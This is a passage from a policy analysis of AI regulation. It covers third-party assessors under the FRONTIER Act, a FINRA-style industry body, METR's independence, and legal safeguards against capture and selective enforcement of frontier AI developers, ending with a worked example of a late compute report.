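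Under the bill, very large developers don't have to hire a licensed organisation until the Under Secretary has licensed one with the capacity to take on the work, and they then have up to a year to do so. An Under Secretary who wanted to spare them the strictest assessments could delay the first licence. The Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, could also threaten to revoke the licence of an assessor that was too hard on a favoured company. Expert panels would advise on licences, but their advice wouldn't bind the Under Secretary.

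The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, review the market for assessors every year. The office would count the licensed organisations, check whether they could meet demand and look for threats to their independence, and it could then recommend changes. This review would be valuable because the office doesn't answer to the Commerce Department. The office might find, for example, that one organisation earned 70% of its income from a single developer.

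| Design | Who selects the assessor? | Who pays? | Who can remove it? | Who sees the full report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gujarat, old system** | The plant | The plant | The authorities, in principle | The plant and the regulator |
| **Gujarat, experiment** | Random draw | Central pool | The authorities, in principle | The plant and the regulator |
| **SB 813** | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The developer may pay | Government Operations Agency | The law doesn't specify |
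| **AB 1405** | The client | The client | Government Operations Agency | The client |
| **FRONTIER Act, yearly audit** | The developer | The developer may pay | No licence to remove | The developer; the clauses on officials' access conflict |
| **FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment** | The developer, from licensed organisations | The bill doesn't specify; probably the developer | Under Secretary of Commerce | The developer and the Under Secretary |

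Two clauses on the yearly audit conflict, in what looks like a drafting mistake. One gives officials access only to a redacted report, while the other requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes to send the Under Secretary the full version.

An earlier draft federal bill would have required every "large" frontier developer to hire a licensed organisation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* applies that requirement only to the "very large" tier. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics had called the earlier audit rules aggressive. Their criticism may have led to the change, but the shortage of qualified assessors may have too.

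Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill's flexibility because it licenses assessors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, another supporter, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods over time. But auditors also competed in Gujarat, and plants used that competition to get clean reports. Competition improves quality only when the customer wants an accurate answer, and under the *FRONTIER Act* the customer would be the developer rather than the officials who would want one.

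Six representatives, three from each party, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further progress by early September. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

An amendment could fix the bill's main weakness by having the Under Secretary assign each very large developer a licensed organisation with no conflict of interest, and pay that organisation from fees. The bill already requires large developers to pay fees that cover the cost of registration, so a system for collecting the money would exist.

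### A FINRA for AI

The body Demis Hassabis has proposed, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), would rely on the industry in another way. FINRA is a private non-profit that nearly every American stockbroking firm serving the public must join. It writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. Members' fees fund most of its work. An AI version could afford specialists who wouldn't work for a government salary, and it could update its tests faster than an agency can usually change a regulation.

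But FINRA regulates brokers under the supervision of the SEC, which approves its rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without government review.

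AI has no equivalent of the SEC. CAISI can test models, but it has no general power to approve an industry body's rules or overturn its penalties. If Congress created an industry body like FINRA for AI without a strong agency above it, nobody could force that body to tighten a weak rule. A strong agency could, but its officials would need to know enough to tell when the body was wrong, so the plan would save less public money and expertise than its supporters might hope.

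The number of members also matters. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can usually offend one without serious consequences. If six AI developers paid equal fees to a similar body, each would provide about 17% of its income. Any one of them could threaten its budget by lobbying Congress to make membership voluntary, and the six could easily agree on what they wanted. A board with a majority of outsiders would help, but the companies would still have most of the technical knowledge.

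The SEC's supervision of FINRA gives investigators a second chance to notice a problem, but both regulators can miss it. FINRA's internal review in 2009 found that it and its predecessor had missed several warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud of about $7 billion. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency had mishandled repeated complaints about Bernard Madoff's even larger fraud.

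### The dispute over METR

David Sacks's doubts about METR raise the question of how independent it is. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit in California that tests what advanced AI models can do with little human help. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and the field is so small that many evaluators and developers have worked together.

METR tries to protect its independence mainly by not accepting payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It relies mostly on donations, so a developer can't threaten its income by refusing to renew a contract. This rule is stricter than SB 813, which lets the developer pay. But METR has accepted free access to models and computing credits from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. These don't pay salaries, but they are valuable to a group whose work depends on testing the newest models.

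Relying on a firm for access can compromise an auditor's independence as much as taking its money. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text. METR said this wasn't true of its other published reports, and explained that OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but an auditor that needs a firm's approval to publish isn't fully independent of that firm, even if it takes no money.

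Donations can also create a bias, though not necessarily towards leniency. Donors who worry about AI disasters may prefer to fund evaluators that find dangers. Someone who thinks AI safety groups exaggerate the risks, as Sacks does, could therefore distrust METR even if it had no ties to any company. Publishing methods and data helps with both concerns because other researchers can repeat the tests if they have access to the same model.

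The *FRONTIER Act* would improve access more than METR can on its own. A licensed organisation would have a legal right to see the records and systems of the very large developer that hired it, and the developer couldn't block the organisation's report to the Under Secretary. METR could probably keep its ban on company payments, since the bill doesn't require an assessor to charge a fee. But a developer that disliked METR's findings could replace it with another licensed organisation.

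## Which legal safeguards make selective enforcement harder?

An audit that finds problems doesn't protect the public if the official who receives it does nothing. Most legal safeguards against selective enforcement are meant to ensure that no single official can drop a case, or bring one out of spite, without someone else noticing. There is fairly good evidence from past cases for having a second authority that can correct the first. It is harder to say how much discretion officials should lose, because discretion can also be useful. In Gujarat, researchers estimated that pollution inspections did three times as much good when officials chose the targets as when targets were picked at random.

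### Designing the agency

A company can pressure an agency through anyone who controls its budget, its leaders' jobs or its staff's careers. American lawyers have focused on the leaders' jobs, and usually call an agency independent if the president can't dismiss its head without a good reason. In *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010), the law professor Rachel Barkow argued that other features are often just as important when the organised pressure comes from one side. These include the agency's source of funding, its officials' qualifications and later jobs, how it shares power with other federal agencies and the states, and its ability to win political allies.

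AI fits her description only partly, since Anthropic and safety groups fund lobbying for some rules. But when an agency decides whether to drop a case against one developer, that developer will usually be the best-funded party with a stake in the decision.

Barkow compared two consumer protection agencies. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which relied on the traditional protections, has been notoriously ineffective, according to Jotwell's review of her article. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, had several of the less familiar protections. For example, it gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so it doesn't need a yearly funding vote in Congress.

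Independent funding spared the bureau annual budget fights, but it couldn't help when the bureau's own head didn't want to spend the money. The Supreme Court struck down the director's protection from dismissal in 2020 but upheld the bureau's funding in 2024, a decision that AIER's *Appropriations, Ambition, and the Madisonian Constitution* criticises. In February 2025 the acting head, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter, and he ordered staff to stop most of their work. That July, Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half.

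New York's RAISE Act similarly charges large developers for the cost of the office that registers them. If a formula sets each compulsory charge, no single developer can threaten to withdraw its money. But independent funding also deprives legislators of one way to restrain an agency that abuses its power. Where protection from dismissal is weak, AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* suggests other restraints, including clearer statutes, stronger disclosure requirements and rules that nobody can change before a fixed date.

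A developer that loses an argument at an agency can also take it to the White House, where an office reviews most agencies' draft rules. Barkow cites a Government Accountability Office study in which this review led to significant changes in eight of 12 rules. The review can improve a rule by bringing in economists and other agencies. But she argues that it tends to favour industry, and she cites a case that looks like bribery, in which White House aides promised to intervene in a workplace safety rule in exchange for a large contribution from the textile industry to President Nixon's re-election campaign.

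Exempting an agency from this review wouldn't stop private calls from the White House. Barkow notes that Vice President Dick Cheney contacted lower-ranking officials directly. Congress could require an agency to log every contact with the White House about a named developer and to publish the log once the case ends. Officials could still meet in person without logging it, but they would be breaking a clear rule.

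In-house experts make an agency less dependent on what developers choose to tell it, which is one reason Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government. Paying 30 engineers $300,000 a year above normal agency salaries would cost an extra $9 million a year. Developers could still hire these engineers away, or hint that they might. American ethics law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect a company they are negotiating a job with, but it doesn't cover officials who only hope for one. A broad ban on later industry jobs could deter good recruits, so a narrower rule might forbid officials to join a developer within a year of deciding its case, but let them join its competitors.

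Bagley's reply to Barkow, *Agency Hygiene* (2010), objected that Congress has little reason to redesign an agency that companies have already captured, because voters would hardly notice the reform and the companies would fight it. Bagley proposed a permanent body to investigate allegations of capture, because outsiders can rarely tell whether an agency has been captured. For example, oil and gas pipeline accidents had killed 60 people in five years, but the federal pipeline regulator might have been captured, short of money or legal powers, or incompetent.

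Federal agencies already have inspectors general, internal watchdogs with almost unlimited access to their agencies' files. Bagley called them fiercely independent but thought they focused too much on fraud and waste to take the place of the body he proposed. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night, so a new body would need stronger protection against dismissal than they had.

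### More than one enforcer

If only one office can bring a case, a developer needs to influence only that office. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows mathematically that dividing a regulator's tasks and sources of information among several bodies can reduce the danger of capture, even if none of the bodies is benevolent.

In a simplified example, a developer would pay up to $20 million to hide a violation, and every $2 it spends on favours is worth $1 to officials. It can therefore offer favours worth at most $10 million to them. If reporting the violation is worth $6 million to one agency's officials, in pride and career prospects, the developer can offer them more than that to stay quiet. If two agencies know about the violation, it has to offer each of them more than $6 million, and the total of more than $12 million exceeds its limit.

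According to Laffont and Martimort, the mathematical result holds as long as the regulators offer only deals that the company would accept whatever its true situation. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that having two regulators reduces the profit a company makes from its private information, but also reduces economic efficiency. In practice, two agencies may also demand the same documents twice or give conflicting orders.

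The best real-world evidence that checks by other regulators make selective enforcement harder comes from Ireland, where fines for technology companies rose sharply after other European privacy authorities intervened. The AI Act has no such check on the AI Office.

A second enforcer helps much less if both respond to the same pressure. Suppose each would drop a strong case against a favoured developer 60% of the time. If they decide independently, both drop it 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), but if shared pressure leads them to make the same decision every time, both drop it 60% of the time. An elected state attorney general and a federal agency therefore make a better pair than two offices that answer to the same president.

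A second enforcer also gives hostile officials another chance to bring an unfounded case against an unpopular developer. If each of two independent enforcers has a 10% chance of bringing one, the chance of at least one such case is 19%. Courts protect better against unfounded cases, provided the developer can get a quick hearing. Anthropic had little of that protection in June 2026 because Congress had exempted export controls from most ordinary court review.

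California's attorney general can now enforce SB 53 even if federal officials do nothing, and attorneys general in New York and Illinois will have similar powers from January 2027. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would also override state laws on frontier AI. If Congress overrode those laws, a decision by the Commerce Department not to act would usually be final, though states might still be able to use general laws, such as the consumer-protection laws under which eight of them sued OpenAI.

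Congress could instead write a single set of federal rules and let the states enforce it too. Jotwell lists shared enforcement among Barkow's safeguards, since state officials may face different political pressures from federal ones. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, for example, lets both the FTC and state attorneys general sue. Developers would no longer face a patchwork of rules, although attorneys general might interpret the same rule differently.

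The children's privacy law also bars states from suing a company while the FTC has a case pending against it for the same violation. An AI law shouldn't copy this rule, because a federal agency friendly to a company could file a weak case just to keep the states out. Congress could prevent this by letting states object to a settlement and sue if the federal case stalls.

### Public-interest groups and private suits

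Regulators benefit from cooperating with companies. A developer is more likely to report a mistake early if it expects help than if it expects the maximum fine. But Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, observed that the features of a relationship that encourage cooperation often also encourage capture and corruption. The usual remedies for these problems, such as limiting discretion or rotating staff, make cooperation harder.

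They proposed adding a public-interest group as a third party, with access to the same information as the regulator, a role in negotiations with the company, and the same right to sue. The regulator could still offer a lenient settlement, but the group could challenge one that lacked good justification. Access to information would be especially valuable in AI because the states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. A group that had signed a confidentiality agreement could read every report and notice if a regulator pursued one developer's lapses but ignored another's.

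The argument for giving public interest groups a role in regulation is mostly theoretical, and *Tripartism* supports it with game theory. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite's work, objects that they don't take the many subtle influences of interest groups seriously enough. A group with access might serve its donors instead of the public, and some donors to AI policy groups are developers. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is to let rival groups compete for the role. Laffont and Tirole also modelled advocacy groups that use public hearings to challenge a regulator too close to its industry. In their model, the benefit depends on how effective the groups are.

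A public body can do similar work without private donors. The conclusion of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a Tobin Project book, lists consumer programmes attached to regulators and official "devil's advocates" within agencies among possible safeguards. Texas, for example, has an Office of Public Insurance Counsel, whose lawyers represent consumers before the state's insurance regulator. But a governor who disliked such an office could appoint a passive leader or cut its budget.

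Private lawsuits go further because they don't depend on the regulator. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, citizens can sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already prosecuting the polluter diligently. But federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered, or are about to suffer, a concrete injury. A fisherman can cite the pollution of a river he fishes in, but hardly anyone could show that a missing safety framework had harmed them personally. State courts can set looser rules on who may sue.

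Private suits also attract plaintiffs who hope a company will pay to settle a weak case. A state could reduce that risk by letting approved groups sue only for a court order to publish an overdue document, not for damages. A judge can decide fairly easily whether a developer has published its framework, but whether the framework is good enough is much harder to decide, so the state might leave that question to officials.

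### Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a developer has broken the law. Employees of AI developers had more legal protection in 2026 than before, but that protection varied by jurisdiction.

| Law | Start | Whom it protects | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | January 2026 | Employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | None |
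| **EU Whistleblower Directive** | August 2026 for breaches of the AI Act | Workers, former workers, contractors and some others who learn of a breach through work | None |
| **Illinois's general Whistleblower Act** | January 2027 for breaches of the AI law | Employees | None |
| **New York's general labour law** | Already in force; the RAISE Act starts in January 2027 | Employees, former employees and some contractors who reasonably believe a law has been broken | None |

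SB 53 forbids developers to use contracts that stop these employees from reporting serious dangers or violations. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem through it. The EU's AI Office has run a confidential online reporting channel since November 2025.

An engineer who runs a developer's computing cluster might know how much compute the developer actually used for training but not be responsible for safety incidents, so SB 53's whistleblower protection might not apply. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she told a government agency about a suspected violation. The EU directive covers more people, but an employee in San Francisco would find it hard to use against an American employer.

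Some evidence suggests that rewards encourage people to report fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged corporate frauds in America. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the public money recovered, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs in many other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

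Whistleblower rewards work best when fines are large. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. If California copied this scheme, including the threshold, someone who reported a single violation of SB 53 would earn nothing, because the maximum penalty is $1 million. Without the threshold, the reward would be at most $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year. A 30% reward from a €600 million EU fine would be €180 million, which might tempt some people to make speculative claims.

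A developer can also limit who sees sensitive figures or penalise people financially for speaking out. Under OpenAI's earlier exit agreements, former employees could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms in May 2024 after they became public. Whistleblowers also achieve little if they can report only to the office that is protecting the company, so the law should let them report to a second enforcer.

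### Publishing decisions and reasons

In 1971 the Nixon administration settled antitrust cases against the conglomerate ITT, and it emerged that an ITT subsidiary had pledged money towards the Republican convention. Congress responded with the Tunney Act of 1974. The act requires the Justice Department to publish each proposed settlement of a civil antitrust case, explain it and accept comments for 60 days. A judge must then decide whether the settlement is in the public interest.

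Court review of settlements can help, but it can come late. In June 2025 the Justice Department settled its challenge to Hewlett Packard Enterprise's $14 billion purchase of Juniper Networks. It then dismissed two senior antitrust officials, one of whom, Roger Alford, said that lobbyists had corrupted the process. The department said it had settled on the merits. A judge had to review the settlement, and in November he let a group of state attorneys general join the proceedings, but the companies had already merged in July.

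An AI law could require officials to publish settlements, decisions to designate or exempt a model, and reasons for closing a case. The AI Act already requires the Commission to keep a public list of models with systemic risk. But neither that Act nor the three state acts require officials to explain publicly why they closed an investigation.

Published reasons would help a developer that officials had singled out. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that criminal defendants who allege selective prosecution must show some evidence that the government spared similar people before they can get its files. A developer can seldom find such evidence if closed cases are secret. Published reasons would also help people who suspect leniency. American courts rarely review an agency's decision not to act, but when the European Commission rejects a formal antitrust complaint,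 the complainant gets a written decision and can challenge it in court.

Publication can expose security flaws or damage a company that did nothing wrong. Officials could delay publication or remove sensitive details, but removing a developer's name would do little to hide its identity because there are so few large developers. Officials could also get around the rule by giving the same vague reason every time. Or they could resolve problems informally before opening a case, so the record should start with the first contact about a possible violation.

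### Reviewing thresholds on a timetable

Developers can lobby for a higher compute threshold whenever the politics favor them. A law could make this harder by fixing the threshold for a set period and having an independent body, with no members from the firms, review it on a known date using published evidence. The drawback is that better training methods would make the threshold less suitable before the review.

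There is little direct evidence on whether such reviews prevent capture, but America's closure of military bases is a useful comparison. Members of Congress fought to save bases in their own districts, so Congress had independent commissions propose lists of bases to close. Under the procedure used from 1990, each list took effect in full unless Congress rejected it, which it never did.

California's yearly review is much weaker because it only produces recommendations. Even a stronger review could fail if the reviewers got all their information from developers. They would need access to compute records and incident reports, as well as money to commission their own tests.

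### Should penalties be automatic?

If officials had to impose a fixed penalty for every violation, they would find it harder to spare allies or single out opponents. California's water boards, for example, must charge at least $3,000 for each serious violation of a water pollution discharge permit, and state law later began counting each full 30 days that a monitoring report was late as a serious violation. Even a small sewage plant that had stayed within its pollution limits could owe large sums for late reports, so the legislature later softened the rule for some of these cases. The boards also fell behind in imposing the mandatory penalties, and in 2008 the state began a campaign to clear the backlog.

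Fixed penalties may also just move discretion to an earlier stage. An official who can't reduce a fine can decide not to record the violation. In a 2014 study, Marit Rehavi and Sonja Starr found something similar in American criminal cases. Prosecutors' initial choice of charges, particularly charges with mandatory minimum sentences, could explain at least half of the otherwise unexplained gap between Black and white defendants' sentences.

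Discretion can also make enforcement more effective. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator. According to J-PAL, they randomly chose 481 of 960 highly polluting plants for extra inspections and left the other 479 under the usual system. Each chosen plant got one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. Officials couldn't choose which of these plants got the extra visits.

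Inspections at the chosen plants roughly doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the officials' own inspections. When they could choose, officials inspected half the plants less than once a year, but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the inspections officials assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

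This estimate comes from a model in which the regulator tries to reduce pollution as much as possible, so it doesn't show how a captured regulator would use the same freedom. The experiment was also about which plants to inspect, not which to punish. The officials had poor information about plants' pollution, so better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

The same reasoning applies to AI inspections. Suppose four of 20 developers are hiding serious violations, and an agency can carry out five thorough inspections a year. If it chose developers by lottery, it would find one violator on average. If officials had enough information to pick a violator 60% of the time, they would find three on average.

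If the agency reserves one of the five inspections for a lottery among the developers it hasn't chosen, it should find about 2.5 violators a year. The four targeted inspections find 2.4, and the random one adds about 0.1 because 1.6 violators remain among the other 16 developers. The agency finds about half a violator fewer each year than it would by targeting all five inspections, but no official can guarantee that a favoured developer will escape inspection. Since there are so few large developers, an agency might also be able to give each of them a basic check every year.

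Automatic penalties seem best suited to violations that are easy to verify and require little judgment, such as a missing document. For serious violations, a law could set a normal range of penalties and let officials depart from it if they publish their reasons.

### A late compute report

Suppose a law requires developers to report within 14 days of passing a compute threshold. A large developer called Northfield passes it on March 1, so its report is due on March 15. It releases the model on May 1 and files the report on May 14, 60 days late. Its lawyers say the engineers disagreed about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data.

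If a single enforcer has full discretion, an official might phone Northfield's lawyers, accept their explanation and close the matter. That could be sensible, because the counting rules are unclear, or it could be a favour from an official who hopes to work at Northfield. Outsiders can't tell which, because no document records the call.

In August a smaller developer, Redwell, files its report 20 days late and gives the same explanation. The agency, which Redwell has publicly criticised, fines it $500,000. Redwell may suspect bias, but it doesn't know about Northfield's late report, so it can't make the comparison a court would want to see.

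Now suppose the law requires each report to give the date when the model passed the threshold, and the agency publishes that date, the deadline and the date it received the report. Everyone can see on May 14 that Northfield is 60 days late. Northfield automatically owes $1,000 for each day, or $60,000. The agency then has 30 days to decide whether to seek a larger penalty and must publish its reasons. It decides against a larger penalty because it believes the engineers' disagreement was genuine.

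The file goes to a state attorney general, who can enforce the same rule. She notices that Northfield released the model 13 days before it filed the report, so she demands its internal messages. If they confirm the disagreement, she closes the case, and the public has more reason to trust the agency's decision. If they show that managers knew in early March and told staff to wait until after the launch, she can sue Northfield for deliberate concealment.

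Selective enforcement is harder when some penalties are automatic, the agency must explain why it treats one company more harshly than another, and case files are published. Suppose two developers, Redwell and Northfield, both miss a deadline, and Redwell pays an automatic charge of $20,000. If the agency wants another $500,000 from Redwell, it has to explain why Redwell's delay was worse than Northfield's. If the explanation is weak, Redwell can use Northfield's published file to challenge it in court.

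The second system costs more because two offices may review the same papers and developers need more lawyers. Northfield could also defeat it by claiming that its model passed the threshold on April 30. The report would then appear to be on time, so there would be no charge and no file for the attorney general to review. An official might wonder why the model passed the threshold only a day before its release, but proving the lie would require Northfield's compute records or an employee who had seen them.
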